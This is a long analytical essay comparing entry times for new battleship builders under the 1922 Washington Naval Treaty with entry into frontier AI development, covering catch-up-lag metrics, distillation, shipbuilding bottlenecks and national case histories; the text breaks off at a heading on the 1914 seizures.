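# How quickly new competitors could enter battleship building and frontier AI

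## What counts as entering, and how a lag is measured

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington that limited the number and size of their battleships but bound no other states. An agreement with a fixed list of members is useful only while outsiders can't build what it limits, and no other state completed a rival battle fleet while the treaty was in force. A similar agreement on artificial intelligence looks less promising, because companies that trail the leading developers match their earlier results within months, and some then release their models for anyone to copy. However, most of the available figures measure only how far these companies trail the leaders, which is different from how quickly a new competitor could enter.

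### The five powers and their ships

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, convened the Washington conference in 1921. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a short history for the US Navy, describes a public tired of war and governments anxious to save money. The conveners left Germany out because they believed the Treaty of Versailles had already settled German disarmament.

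Article IV of the *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (official text, UK Foreign Office, 1924) allows 525,000 tons of capital ships each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy, a ratio of 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. These ceilings were for the fleets once new ships had replaced old ones. Until then, each power could keep the ships that the treaty lists by name: 22 British, 18 American, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. Reference works sometimes get the ceilings wrong. Somogyi and Blanton give 500,000 and 300,000 tons instead of 525,000 and 315,000. Their figures may come from the tonnages the United States and Japan kept at the outset (500,650 and 301,320).

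Naval writers had used "capital ship" loosely for the most important ships in a fleet, but the treaty needed a definition that an inspector could check. For ships built after the treaty, it defines a capital ship as any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaces more than 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre. The tonnage is "standard displacement", the weight of the ship ready for sea with crew, ammunition and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

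A ship could meet this legal definition and still be far too weak to compete. The members could build ships of up to 35,000 tons with 16-inch guns. An 11,000-ton ship with 9-inch guns would legally have been a capital ship, but it would have been no match for Japan's 33,800-ton *Nagato*. Entry therefore requires a first ship fit to fight the ones the members already had.

### Frontier models, compute, open weights and distillation

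A frontier model is an AI model at or close to the best capability available at a given date. As with battleships, lawmakers wanted a definition that was easier to check. California's law on frontier developers covers any foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, as Mayer Brown (2025) summarizes it. Compute, the computing power used to develop, train and run models, serves the same purpose in this law as tonnage did in 1922. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, operations used for later fine-tuning count towards the total. The National Law Review notes that the state must also review the definition every year, whereas the naval treaty provided for one conference on technical developments, after eight years.

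The Californian line errs in the opposite direction from the naval one. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its data, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148.2 and was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the legal threshold. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released half a year earlier, scores 147.4 and used an estimated 5 × 10^26. The compute figures are rough, especially Grok's, and the scores are too close to rank the models. Even so, a developer could evidently match a recent leading model without appearing in a count of 10^26-operation models.

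Two further terms, open weights and distillation, concern copying. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download it, run it and build on it, as Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers send it prompts over an interface. Distillation means training one model on responses collected from another, and it works even on closed models. The developer can target a particular skill by choosing the prompts. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists ordinary uses, such as making a smaller version of one's own model, but focuses on Chinese developers who, it alleges, harvest answers from American models at scale and without permission.

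### Entry time and catch-up lag

Entry time runs from a newcomer's decision to compete to its first competitive ship or model. Catch-up lag is the time between a leader reaching some level and a follower reaching the same level. The example below, with invented dates and scores, shows how much the two can differ.

| Date | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | already in business | decides to compete |
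| 1 May 2030 | releases a model scoring 110 | |
| 1 October 2030 | releases a model scoring 130 | |
| 1 November 2030 | | releases a model scoring 110 |
| 1 May 2031 | | releases a model scoring 120 |
| 1 January 2032 | | releases a model scoring 130 |

If 110 counts as competitive in November 2030, the follower's entry time is 34 months. Its catch-up lag at 110 is six months, which is the figure a newspaper would report.

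The difference arises because the lag is measured only from when the leader arrives, and by then this follower had already spent 28 months hiring people and buying chips. Real followers also start work well before they catch up. Alibaba's Qwen-7B scored 106 on the ECI in September 2023, and the company developed further models for two and a half years before Qwen 3.6 Max reached 150 in April 2026.

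A lag also leaves out failures. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and measures how long ago the frontier was at that level. When the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 with a score of 146.6, the measured lag didn't change because Kimi K2.5 was already out with 148.2. A company that spent heavily for two years and came fifth wouldn't change it either, so the lag would be the same whether one newcomer in two succeeded or one in fifty.

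A follower may also owe its position to the leader. CNAS argues that distillation lets Chinese developers remain "an even faster follower" while export controls leave them with a large and growing shortage of compute. If that is right, a follower can have a short lag despite a severe shortage of the main input, and the lag is weak evidence of what it could do with no one ahead of it. CNAS is arguing for stronger countermeasures, and it concedes that analysts lack the data to measure how much distillation helps. It also estimates that large training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which makes easy entry for just anybody unlikely.

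Finally, a benchmark score describes one model answering questions. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out that the number of copies each side could run, and how fast, would matter in a real contest, and that this depends on its chips. Similarly, a navy's strength depends on how many battleships it has as well as how good each one is.

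### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

On 1 November 2030, the invented follower releases a model that scores 110, a score the leader first reached on 1 May. The backward-looking gap, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score, is therefore six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this gap as D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model scored at least as high. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current best score. That score is 130, and the follower will reach it on 1 January 2032, so the gap is 14 months.

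The two diverge because they divide the same distance by different speeds. Suppose the leader is V points ahead, has been gaining a points a month, and the follower gains b points a month. Then

backward-looking gap = V / a, and forward-looking gap = V / b.

If the leader and the follower move at the same steady speed, the gaps are equal. Here V is 20 points. The leader gained those points within the past six months, and the follower will take 14 months to gain them.

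Only the backward-looking gap can be measured today, since the forward-looking gap depends on models that do not exist yet. *How far behind are open models* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, with R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which crossed several of the same score thresholds on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months are both the forward-looking gap as of September and the backward-looking gap as of January. Which date an analyst assigns to a gap affects the apparent trend. If each gap is dated by the leader's release, recent months include only the gaps that followers closed quickly, because the slower ones are still open, and followers appear to be speeding up. Ihle and colleagues use the follower's date for this reason.

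Forecasts of the forward-looking gap depend on the date they count from. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's new Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in the backward-looking sense, and projected that Chinese developers would take 8.6 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The second range counts from Mythos Preview's release in April. Counted from Kimi K3's announcement in mid-July, the same projected dates are only about five to eight months away, which removes much of the difference between the two ranges.

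A smaller ambiguity arises because scores jump between releases. The invented follower scored 120 in May 2031, but the leader had gone straight from 110 to 130. The follower's lag is seven months if measured from the 130 model, twelve if measured from the 110 model, and nine and a half if measured from the point where a straight line between the two reaches 120. Statistical tolerance matters about as much. Epoch AI treats a follower as level with an older leader unless the leader is significantly better, and gets an average lag of four months for early 2026. If the follower must have the higher score outright, the average is six. The lag also depends on what is tested. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) matched one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to a closed model four months older on narrow hacking tasks and to one seven months older on long ones.

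The forward-looking gap is more useful for a treaty than the backward-looking one, though it is uncertain. In 1922 the members of the Washington Naval Treaty agreed, with a few exceptions, to lay down no new capital ships for ten years. Under a freeze like that, the leader stops advancing and a follower that keeps going can catch up. If the invented leader stopped at 130 in October 2030 and the follower kept its pace, the follower would draw level in January 2032, 15 months later. The six-month backward-looking gap would have badly understated how much time the signatories had. The follower might take even longer if it depends on learning from the leader's new models, because it could slow down once they stopped coming.

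### Builders, buyers and copiers

The naval treaty distinguishes building a battleship from buying one. Article V bans oversized ships "acquired by, or constructed by, for, or within the jurisdiction of" any member. A builder needs the whole supply chain at home: shipyards, armour, guns, and the mountings that carry and load the guns. A buyer needs money and a willing foreign yard. It can own a first-class ship a few years after signing a contract and still be unable to build another, and its supplier can refuse the next order. The treaty also regulated ships that members built for outsiders.

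In AI, the builder is a developer that trains its own model on compute it owns or rents. The buyer pays for access to someone else's closed model. The buyer never holds the model and can use it only while the seller keeps the account open, so in this respect it is worse off than a navy that has taken delivery of a battleship.

The two cases differ in what an entrant gets by copying. A state that obtained a battleship's plans still had to build the ship, whereas a company that downloads an open-weight model has a finished product the same day, at the full capability its developer released. Downloading the model doesn't enable the company to produce the next, better one, but the company can modify this one and keep running it without anyone's permission. Distillation falls between copying and building, because the distiller still needs its own model to train and the compute to train it.

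The number of entrants depends on what an agreement is meant to control. If the danger is in possessing a capable model, everyone who downloads a sufficiently capable open model has entered, and entry takes almost no time once the model is released. If the danger is in pushing the frontier further, only builders and perhaps the more ambitious distillers count.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

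Shipyard records give the dates on which a yard laid a keel and finished the ship. They measure how fast established builders worked, so they give only a minimum for a newcomer's entry time. The 1922 rules allowed about three years for construction, since a member could lay a new keel seventeen years after completing the old ship and replace that ship at twenty. Histories of states that tried to acquire battleships measure entry time more closely, because they run from the decision to the finished ship or the cancelled order. They include failures, but there are few of them and the circumstances vary a good deal. Accounts of young AI companies provide the same measurement for models, along with the money and compute used, though firms that gave up early have probably left fewer accounts.

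Benchmark series measure how long the best follower took to catch up with the leader, not how long a new competitor would take to enter. Copying experiments measure how much a given quantity of one model's output improves another. As CNAS notes, a clean experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, but outsiders lack the models and data to do this for the most important cases. Only modelled estimates exist for the future gap, and they rest on assumptions about compute, talent and what the follower learns from the leader. Treaty texts show which newcomers an agreement would cover and whether anyone could add them to the list, but they contain no measurements of speed.

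## Shipbuilding records: how long a battleship took and what set the pace

In the years around the First World War, experienced yards usually took two to four years to build a capital ship. Heavy guns, gun mountings and thick armour usually took longer than the hull, and few firms could make them, so when a ship was finished depended largely on when those parts were ordered.

### From design to sea trials

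The Admiralty, the department that ran the British navy, could spend two years on a design before construction began. The Lord Nelson class was the last British battleship design before HMS *Dreadnought*. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Ships Cover for HMS Agamemnon (1906) & HMS Lord Nelson (1906)*, the first papers date from October 1902, and the details were not close to final until August 1904. The builders laid the keels of both ships in May 1905 and finished *Lord Nelson* in October 1908, six years after the first paper.

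Once the Admiralty had placed its orders, work went on in several places at once. The shipyard built the hull on a slip, a sloping berth from which the hull could slide into the water. Steelworks rolled and hardened the armour, engine works built the machinery, and ordnance works made the guns and mountings. After the launch, the yard moved the hull to a dock or basin for fitting out, which included lowering the turrets into place. Trials of the engines and guns came last.

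A yard could build a hull faster by hiring more men and working longer hours, but guns were harder to speed up. According to the online reference NavWeaps, the British 15-inch gun of 1912 had several steel tubes one inside another, with wire wound along the full length and a jacket on top. Workers had to add the layers in order, and a finished gun could still fail its test firing, as one of the two prototypes did. Turret mountings took even longer. Makers assembled each one in a pit at the works, so the number of pits limited how many they could build at once. The historian Seligmann writes in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that a dreadnought's turrets were so complex that they took longer to complete than the hull.

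In January 1913 a member of parliament asked how many of the heaviest armoured ships could be on British slips at once. Winston Churchill, then the minister responsible for the navy, answered that there were about twenty suitable slips, but that how fast ships were completed depended chiefly on guns, gun mountings and armour (Hansard, 1913).

Rough arithmetic supports him. *Lord Nelson*'s hull occupied its slip for less than 16 months, and at that rate twenty slips could have launched about fifteen hulls a year. But an Admiralty report of May 1908, which Seligmann quotes, put Britain's maximum output at six dreadnoughts a year, each ready two years after the order. The comparison is loose, because the yards needed some slips for other ships and the two figures are five years apart. Even so, Britain could clearly build many more hulls than it could equip with guns and turrets.

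### Official building times

In July 1939 the Admiralty gave parliament average building times for the ships it had ordered during the First World War. Capital ships of 26,500 tons had taken two years and four months, and those of 42,100 tons four years and one month (Hansard, 1939). The largest cruisers had taken three years, and destroyers a year and a half. The Admiralty said that times had varied considerably from yard to yard. The figure for the larger capital ships is probably the building time of a single ship, HMS *Hood*, the only British ship of about that size completed from the wartime orders.

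The table compares these figures with some earlier ones. The Portsmouth average comes from Navypedia, an online warship reference. The German range comes from Seligmann, and the American dates come from the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

| Ships | Period counted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships from Portsmouth Dockyard, 1894–1904 | building time, average | 31 months |
| *Lord Nelson* | keel to completion, 1905–08 | 41 months |
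| *Dreadnought* | keel to entry into service, 1905–06 | 14 months |
| *South Carolina* and *Michigan* (United States) | keel to completion, 1906–10 | just over 3 years |
| Large German warships around 1909 | order to completion | 36–40 months |
| British capital ships of 26,500 tons, ordered 1914–18 | building time, average | 28 months |
| British capital ships of 42,100 tons, ordered 1914–18 | building time, average | 49 months |

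The periods start at different points. Counting from the keel-laying leaves out the months when the yard and its suppliers were collecting material, and those months matter a good deal for *Dreadnought*.

### Why *Dreadnought* took only fourteen months

*Dreadnought*, the first battleship with steam turbines and a uniform battery of big guns, was completed in fourteen months, a record that Navypedia says no one has equalled. Portsmouth Dockyard laid the keel on 2 October 1905, launched the hull four months later, and had the ship at sea for trials a year and a day after the keel was laid. Navypedia mostly credits the dockyard, which was already the most efficient in the country and had once built the battleship *Majestic* in 22 months.

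The ship was built quickly partly because work began well before the keel was laid. A committee settled the main features of the design between January and March 1905. The dockyard started preparing material in May and had put in about 6,000 man-weeks by the official start. Counted from May, the ship took 19 months. The designers had also simplified the hull and kept to a few standard sizes of plate, which the navy ordered well in advance. The dockyard raised the workforce from 1,100 men to 3,000 and the working week from 48 hours to 69.

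*Dreadnought* also needed five turrets before it could be finished. *Lord Nelson* and its sister *Agamemnon*, already under construction, were to have two 12-inch turrets each. History of War's *Lord Nelson class battleships* reports that eight of *Dreadnought*'s ten guns, with their mountings, came from those two ships, which would be their full set of 12-inch guns. Other accounts dispute this, saying that the Admiralty ordered guns and turrets for *Dreadnought* itself in July 1905 and that the new ship only had priority at the works.

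Both versions may be right. Hampshire Prints' *HMS Dreadnought (1906)* (2026), an article by a seller of naval prints, describes an official note of 1 May 1906. According to the note, the two makers, Armstrong and Vickers, had taken gun machinery begun for the older ships and used it for *Dreadnought*, so the orders had in effect changed places. This is weak evidence because the article gives no reference for the note.

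Either way, *Dreadnought* gained time by delaying the other two ships. *Lord Nelson* was started five months before *Dreadnought* but entered service two years after it. A newcomer building its first battleship would have had no other unfinished battleships to take turrets from.

The Admiralty also had a reason to build this one ship as quickly as possible. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Admiral Fisher, the head of the navy and the ship's main promoter, wanted a display of shipbuilding speed that would make rivals hesitate. Ross suggests that Fisher chose Portsmouth because he could control the work there. At Armstrong's private yard, labour disputes delayed the battlecruiser *Invincible* by at least three months. *Dreadnought*'s record shows what the best yard could do once, with priority for all resources, so the British averages are a better guide to a programme of several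 ships.

### Ship prices and naval budgets

Most accounts put *Dreadnought*'s cost at about £1.78 million, although one gives £1.67 million. *Lord Nelson*, a battleship of the older type, had cost £1.65 million, so the new type was not much more expensive. Hansard (1910) gives the British navy's budget for 1910–11 as £40.6 million. One *Dreadnought* would have cost a little over 4% of that. Ross describes four large armoured ships a year as the British norm, and four at *Dreadnought*'s price would have cost about a sixth of the budget.

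A battleship would have taken a larger share of a smaller navy's budget. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Navy Estimates 1908-9*, a speaker put German naval spending at £14 million for the previous year, excluding works, and expected it to reach £23 million in 1911. At the British price, one *Dreadnought* would have cost an eighth of that £14 million, though navies spread the payments over the two or three years of construction.

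By 1921 the price of a new capital ship had risen about fivefold, partly because of wartime inflation. In the comments under *Lion and Vanguard* (2019), a post on the battleship blog Naval Gazing, the blogger puts the planned British G3 class at about £9 million a ship, citing the historian Norman Friedman. Four of them would have cost £36 million, close to half of the navy's £80 million budget for 1921–22. This gave even Britain, which had the largest battle fleet before the war, good reason to want a treaty.

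### How early orders caused the 1909 alarm

Because guns and mountings took so long to make, a navy that wanted a ship sooner had to order them earlier, sometimes before the yard had laid the keel. Such orders could reveal a building programme months before any work was visible on the slip, and governments kept them quiet. In November 1906, a member of Parliament asked when the Admiralty had ordered the 12-inch guns for *Dreadnought* and the two Lord Nelsons, and the government refused to answer (Hansard, 1906).

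Two years later the British were trying to read German orders in the same way. In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships from the next year's programme to their builders, about six months early. According to Seligmann, the Admiralty's attaché in Berlin then confirmed the report. Seligmann also describes how Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers who also gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, walked out on the ice in front of the Schichau yard in Danzig and saw work under way on the keel of a battleship whose contract was not due until April.

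Dawson also reported that Krupp, the main supplier of German heavy guns and armour, was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909. Both products contained nickel, and the main British arms firms together used about the same amount in a full year. An Argentine commission that had toured Krupp's works at Essen told the Admiralty that about a hundred large naval guns were nearing completion there.

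These reports alarmed the Admiralty because it already thought highly of German capacity. In 1908 its director of intelligence, Slade, had concluded that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have at most 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, but now feared it would have 17, and possibly 21, against Britain's 18. The Spectator (1909) reported that Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy, told parliament in March 1909 that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building.

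The intelligence about the contracts was correct. At the end of March Admiral von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval office, admitted he had promised the contracts for two ships, the later *Oldenburg* and *Goeben*, to their builders ahead of time. He said he had wanted a better price and that Schichau, one of the builders, had started early to avoid dismissing workers. The navy still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. Neither ship entered service early. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, three fewer than the Admiralty had expected before the alarm.

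The mistake was to assume that ships begun early would also finish early. British visitors had seen large, modern works and inferred that they produced quickly, but had seen much less of what slowed German builders down. Seligmann mentions hasty design changes, late inspections of important parts and, above all, late armour. The combine that made almost all of the armour had a monopoly and rarely delivered on time.

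Gun production might also have been a limit. In a footnote, Seligmann cites an estimate that Krupp could make four heavy guns a month in 1914. At ten to twelve guns a ship, that is enough for four or five ships a year, about half of what Slade had expected. An observer who counted slips, or even gun workshops, could therefore badly overestimate how many ships a rival could build by missing the slowest step in production.

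Britain took the same approach in response. Parliament allowed the Admiralty to order gun mountings and collect material for four extra battleships before laying them down. In July 1909 McKenna said that he had not yet used this power (Hansard 1909). The following month, a member complained that the delay would put the ships back from November 1911 to April 1912 and crowd the yards (Hansard 1909). In March 1910 McKenna said that the first orders for guns and mountings had gone out in December 1909, and those for armour, hulls and machinery in January (Hansard 1910). The government had promised the ships by 31 March 1912, about 28 months after the first order.

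### What the building pause did to British industry

Between 1912 and 1918, British works made 186 15-inch guns and 58 turrets for them, according to NavWeaps. Demand then collapsed, and the Washington treaty was only partly responsible. The navy's budget fell by nearly half in 1920–21 and by another tenth the year after, mostly before the powers signed the treaty, according to Naval Gazing. The treaty did allow Britain two new battleships, *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Four makers produced about 29 guns of their 16-inch type between them, according to NavWeaps. Britain then laid down no more battleships until its 1936 programme.

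Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a doctoral thesis on the British naval arms industry, reports that established companies failed in significant numbers in the 1920s and 1930s, and that the surviving warship builders formed a cartel that in effect fixed prices. Official supply planners advised the government to ease the bottlenecks, but the cabinet did not act early enough. Miller judges that British warships were more expensive and slower to build as a result.

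Naval Gazing estimates that by early 1939 Britain had enough pits to assemble the 16-inch turrets of only about two ships a year. The Admiralty had put the figure at six in 1908, but turrets were much smaller then, so comparing the two numbers exaggerates the decline. The blog's explanation is that private arms firms did most of the mounting work and couldn't afford to maintain the plant with no battleships to arm. In the United States, government factories did the work and could stay open without orders. The blog calls this explanation a best guess and has found no source that settles it.

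Armour plants probably faced the same difficulty, since merchant shipbuilders had no use for thick hardened plate. Cruisers and aircraft carriers kept some of the industry in work, but they needed much thinner armour and no battleship turrets.

The loss of capacity weakened Britain, but it may have made the treaty more secure. A member that had let its turret works run down couldn't quickly build a larger fleet if it later decided to. The decline also left outsiders with fewer firms to order a battleship from.

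### Scarce mountings in 1936–39 and HMS *Vanguard*

In January 1936 Britain approved a schedule of ten new battleships in five yearly programmes, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. A new treaty signed in London that March limited their guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to ratify by 1 April 1937. The Admiralty expected Japan to refuse and wanted 16-inch guns for the three ships of its 1937 programme. But it had to order the guns by late 1936, and Japan would not state its position before the deadline, so the ships got 14-inch guns. The United States, with a different schedule and industrial base, was able to switch its own new ships to 16-inch guns.

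Three makers produced the 78 British 14-inch guns. Vickers-Armstrong's works at Elswick made 39, the government's Royal Gun Factory made 24 and Beardmore made 15, according to NavWeaps.

The Admiralty ordered the next two British ships, *Lion* and *Temeraire*, in February 1939 and could not expect them before 1943. Each was to have nine 16-inch guns. The Admiralty wanted still more battleships in case of war with both Germany and Japan, but any further ships would have had to wait for turrets. Docks were another constraint, since no home yard could take a ship more than 110 feet wide. This is one reason Britain kept the *Lion* design near 40,000 tons after the treaty powers had raised the limit to 45,000.

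One way round the turret shortage was to reuse four twin 15-inch mountings, made between 1915 and 1917, that were in store at Devonport. The navy had removed them from *Courageous* and *Glorious* when it converted those ships to aircraft carriers. Admiralty staff suggested using them in April 1937 and came back to the idea in 1939. The navy eventually fitted them to the battleship HMS *Vanguard*.

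The plan in 1939 was to order *Vanguard* in August 1940 and deliver it in early 1944. The Admiralty allowed about three and a half years even though the slowest components were already made. Reconditioning old mountings also took time. Vickers-Armstrong's 1939 contract to recondition some 13.5-inch mountings for Turkey allowed 15 months for the first and 24 for the last, according to NavWeaps. The war delayed *Vanguard*, as the Admiralty changed the design several times and gave other ships priority. The builders launched the hull in late 1944 and finished the ship in 1946.

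### The years before the first keel

These building times exclude the years it took to create the shipyards, armour mills and gun factories, just as a data centre's construction time excludes the years it took to build the chip industry that supplies it.

Krupp's expansion suggests how long even an established arms maker could take to add capacity. According to Seligmann, the company enlarged its Essen plant by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908, at a cost of more than 28 million marks. That was roughly £1.4 million at the exchange rate then, less than the price of one *Dreadnought*. Krupp had more than 50,000 employees and a government eager to buy, and it was still building new workshops in 1907. A newcomer would have had to find skilled workers as well as put up the buildings.

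Countries could add hulls more easily than guns. Japan laid down *Satsuma*, a battleship designed to carry twelve 12-inch guns, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*. But 12-inch guns were so scarce that Japan fitted only four and used smaller guns for the rest. Britain had a similar problem when it rearmed. Turrets were still a bottleneck three years after it approved a large programme, even though it had experienced firms and a good deal of surviving plant.

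The figures also include only completed ships. Work on *Lion* and *Temeraire* stopped in May 1940 and neither was completed, so neither raises the average building time.

The minimum entry time depended on how much a newcomer could buy. A state that could buy its guns, mountings and armour abroad might have needed about two years to design its own ship, if it worked at the pace of the Lord Nelson class, and then two and a half to three and a half years to build it. Buying a design as well could have saved most of the first two years. A state that had to make the heavy components at home would have needed longer, but we can't tell from these records how much longer.

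## Case histories: states that tried to acquire battleships

Germany put its first dreadnought into service less than three years after Britain, and Brazil followed three months later. Germany built its ship at home and went on to build a large fleet, while Brazil ordered its ship from a British firm and never learned to build dreadnoughts itself.

Entry time in the table runs from the law, approval or order that committed each state to acquiring the ship. These starting points aren't quite equivalent, so differences of a few months mean little.

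| Case | Decision | In service | Entry time | Foreign help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, *Nassau* | May 1906 | October 1909 | 40 months | little | 13 dreadnought battleships by the end of 1913 |
| Japan, *Kongō* | late 1910 | August 1913 | just under 3 years | Vickers designed and built the ship | three sister ships from Japanese yards by April 1915 |
| Spain, *España* | January 1908 | October 1913 | 69 months | British firms supplied the design and heavy equipment | three small ships, the last in December 1921 |
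| Brazil, *Minas Geraes* | December 1904 | January 1910 | 61 months | bought in Britain | two ships; Brazil sold a third unfinished |
| Argentina, *Rivadavia* | December 1908 | December 1914 | 72 months | bought in the United States | two ships |
| Chile, *Almirante Latorre* | July 1910 | 1920 | about 10 years | bought in Britain | Britain took the ship over in 1914 and later sold it back |
| Ottoman Empire, *Reşadiye* | 1911 | never | none | ordered in Britain | Britain seized this ship and another in 1914 |
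| Germany, *Gneisenau* | 1934 | May 1938 | about 4 years | little | four battleships by 1941 |
| Soviet Union, *Sovetsky Soyuz* | 1936 | never | none | Swiss turbines; designs sought in Italy and the United States | four keels laid, no ship launched |

### Germany's answer to *Dreadnought*

HMS *Dreadnought* entered service on 2 December 1906 and SMS *Nassau* on 1 October 1909, so Germany's catch-up lag was 34 months. *Nassau* could fire eight heavy guns to one side, as many as *Dreadnought*, but it needed twelve guns to do so rather than ten because of its turret arrangement. Its guns were also 11-inch rather than 12-inch.

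*Nassau* also had piston engines. *Dreadnought*'s turbines gave it a speed of 21 knots, while *Nassau* reached about 20. The German navy had rejected turbines for heavy ships in 1905, largely because of their cost. The British company Parsons controlled the technology and wanted a royalty of a million marks for each engine, and German firms weren't ready to make turbines in quantity until 1910. The first large German warship with turbines was the battlecruiser *Von der Tann*, which entered service in September 1910, and the first German battleship with them was *Kaiser*, in August 1912. Germany's lag behind *Dreadnought* was therefore 34 months for a ship with a uniform battery of big guns, 45 months for a capital ship that also had turbines, and 68 months for a battleship with both.

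*Nassau* may not have been a copy of *Dreadnought*, because German designers had reached the central idea before there was a British ship to copy. They began work in 1903 and at first tried to match the heavier secondary guns of Britain's Lord Nelson class. Kaiser Wilhelm II approved a version with only big guns as its main armament on 18 March 1905, more than six months before Portsmouth Dockyard laid *Dreadnought*'s keel. The staff then spent another year enlarging the design, and news of *Dreadnought* may well have influenced the final version.

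Politics also delayed the programme. Admiral von Tirpitz wanted parliament to approve six more battleships, but he dropped the request because members objected to the expense. Larger ships also required widening the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea and enlarging the docks. The yard worked quickly once it started, launching *Nassau* less than eight months after laying the keel and finishing the ship 18 months later, even though a worker had opened a pipe by mistake and sunk the hull to the bottom of the dock.

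Germany could do this because it was already an established builder. Its yards had laid down 24 battleships of the older type since 1890, and Krupp made first-rate guns and armour. Four different yards built the four ships of the *Nassau* class, one each, and all were complete by late 1910. The 40 months from approval to service are therefore the time an experienced builder took to switch to a new type of ship, rather than the time a newcomer would have needed.

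The 34-month gap understates how far behind Germany was, because Britain already had four dreadnought battleships and three battlecruisers when *Nassau* entered service.

### Japan and Spain build with British help

In the 1870s Japan ordered an armoured warship, *Kongō*, from a British yard because no Japanese yard could build one. Between 1899 and 1904 it received eight armoured cruisers from Britain, Germany, France and Italy. The first armoured cruiser built in Japan, *Tsukuba*, entered service in 1907, 29 years after *Kongō*.

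By 1910 Japan could build large warships, but it went back to Britain for the newest technology and ordered the battlecruiser *Kongō* from Vickers. Vickers laid the keel at Barrow in January 1911 and delivered the ship in August 1913, with 14-inch guns of its own design. Three Japanese yards then built sister ships to the same plans. The naval dockyard at Yokosuka took 33 months to build *Hiei*, only two months longer than Vickers had taken to build *Kongō*. Two private yards, Kawasaki and Mitsubishi, took 37 months each to build *Haruna* and *Kirishima*. The naval arsenal at Kure and the private Japan Steel Works, a joint venture with Vickers and Armstrong, learned to make the guns.

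By buying one ship, Japan therefore gained the ability to build more. By 1920 it had completed *Nagato*, a battleship of its own design with 16-inch guns. The purchase took under three years, but it depended on three decades of buying, repairing and building smaller ships. Two naval wars had also given Japan strong reasons to spend the money, and its alliance with Britain left British firms free to sell.

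Spain tried something similar with a much weaker industry. It had lost most of its modern ships in its 1898 war against the United States, and in January 1908 its parliament approved three battleships. The contract went to a new Spanish company in which Armstrong, Vickers and John Brown held shares. The British firms provided the design and much of the expertise, and the company built the ships at the naval yard in Ferrol. Guns, armour and other heavy equipment came largely from Britain.

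Spain's three ships were the smallest dreadnoughts any navy built, at under 16,000 tons, partly because Spain had little money and small docks. The yard laid the keel of *España* in December 1909 and completed the ship in October 1913. The second ship, *Alfonso XIII*, followed in 1915. The yard laid the keel of the last, *Jaime I*, in February 1912 and launched the hull in September 1914. By then Britain was at war and needed its guns and fittings for its own fleet, so it stopped supplying Spain. The yard didn't finish *Jaime I* until December 1921, almost ten years after laying the keel. The ship had 12-inch guns, while the Japanese battleship *Nagato*, already at sea, had 16-inch ones.

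Spain had gained a yard that could assemble a battleship but not the works that could equip one.

### Buying a fleet

Brazil also bought its battleships abroad instead of developing a yard to build them. A law of December 1904 provided for three battleships of the older type, but the government changed the order after *Dreadnought* appeared. Armstrong laid the keel of *Minas Geraes* in April 1907 and finished the ship in January 1910. Vickers completed a sister ship, *São Paulo*, the same year. Each carried twelve 12-inch guns, two more than *Dreadnought*. Brazil briefly owned some of the most powerful battleships in the world, when France, Italy, Russia and Japan had not yet completed a dreadnought.

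*Minas Geraes* took 33 months from keel laying to completion, about as long as a British ship built for the British navy. The table shows a longer time, 61 months, mainly because Brazil had started with a different ship in mind. If Brazil had wanted a dreadnought from the beginning, it could probably have had one in about three years.

Argentina responded to Brazil's dreadnoughts by ordering two from American yards, and Chile then placed its own order with Armstrong. Argentina chose a builder a year after passing its naval law, and the yard then took 55 months to complete *Rivadavia*. Buying a battleship could take as long as building one at home if the buyer negotiated slowly or the yard ran late.

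Buying a ship already under construction was much faster. Brazil had ordered a third battleship from Armstrong but ran short of money, and at the end of 1913 it sold the unfinished hull to the Ottoman Empire. The Ottomans could expect delivery the next summer, about seven months later. Greece, their rival, bought two older battleships from the US Navy in the summer of 1914 and had them within weeks. These ships were out of date, but their guns worked.

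A battle fleet needed thousands of trained men and a dockyard able to maintain it. The contract price of the ships covered neither, and both took longer to acquire than the ships themselves. In November 1910, sailors on both new Brazilian dreadnoughts mutinied, chiefly against flogging, and aimed the ships' guns at Rio de Janeiro until the government gave in. In 1918 one of the two ships, *São Paulo*, left for a refit in New York, and most of its boilers failed on the way.

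### The seizures of 1914

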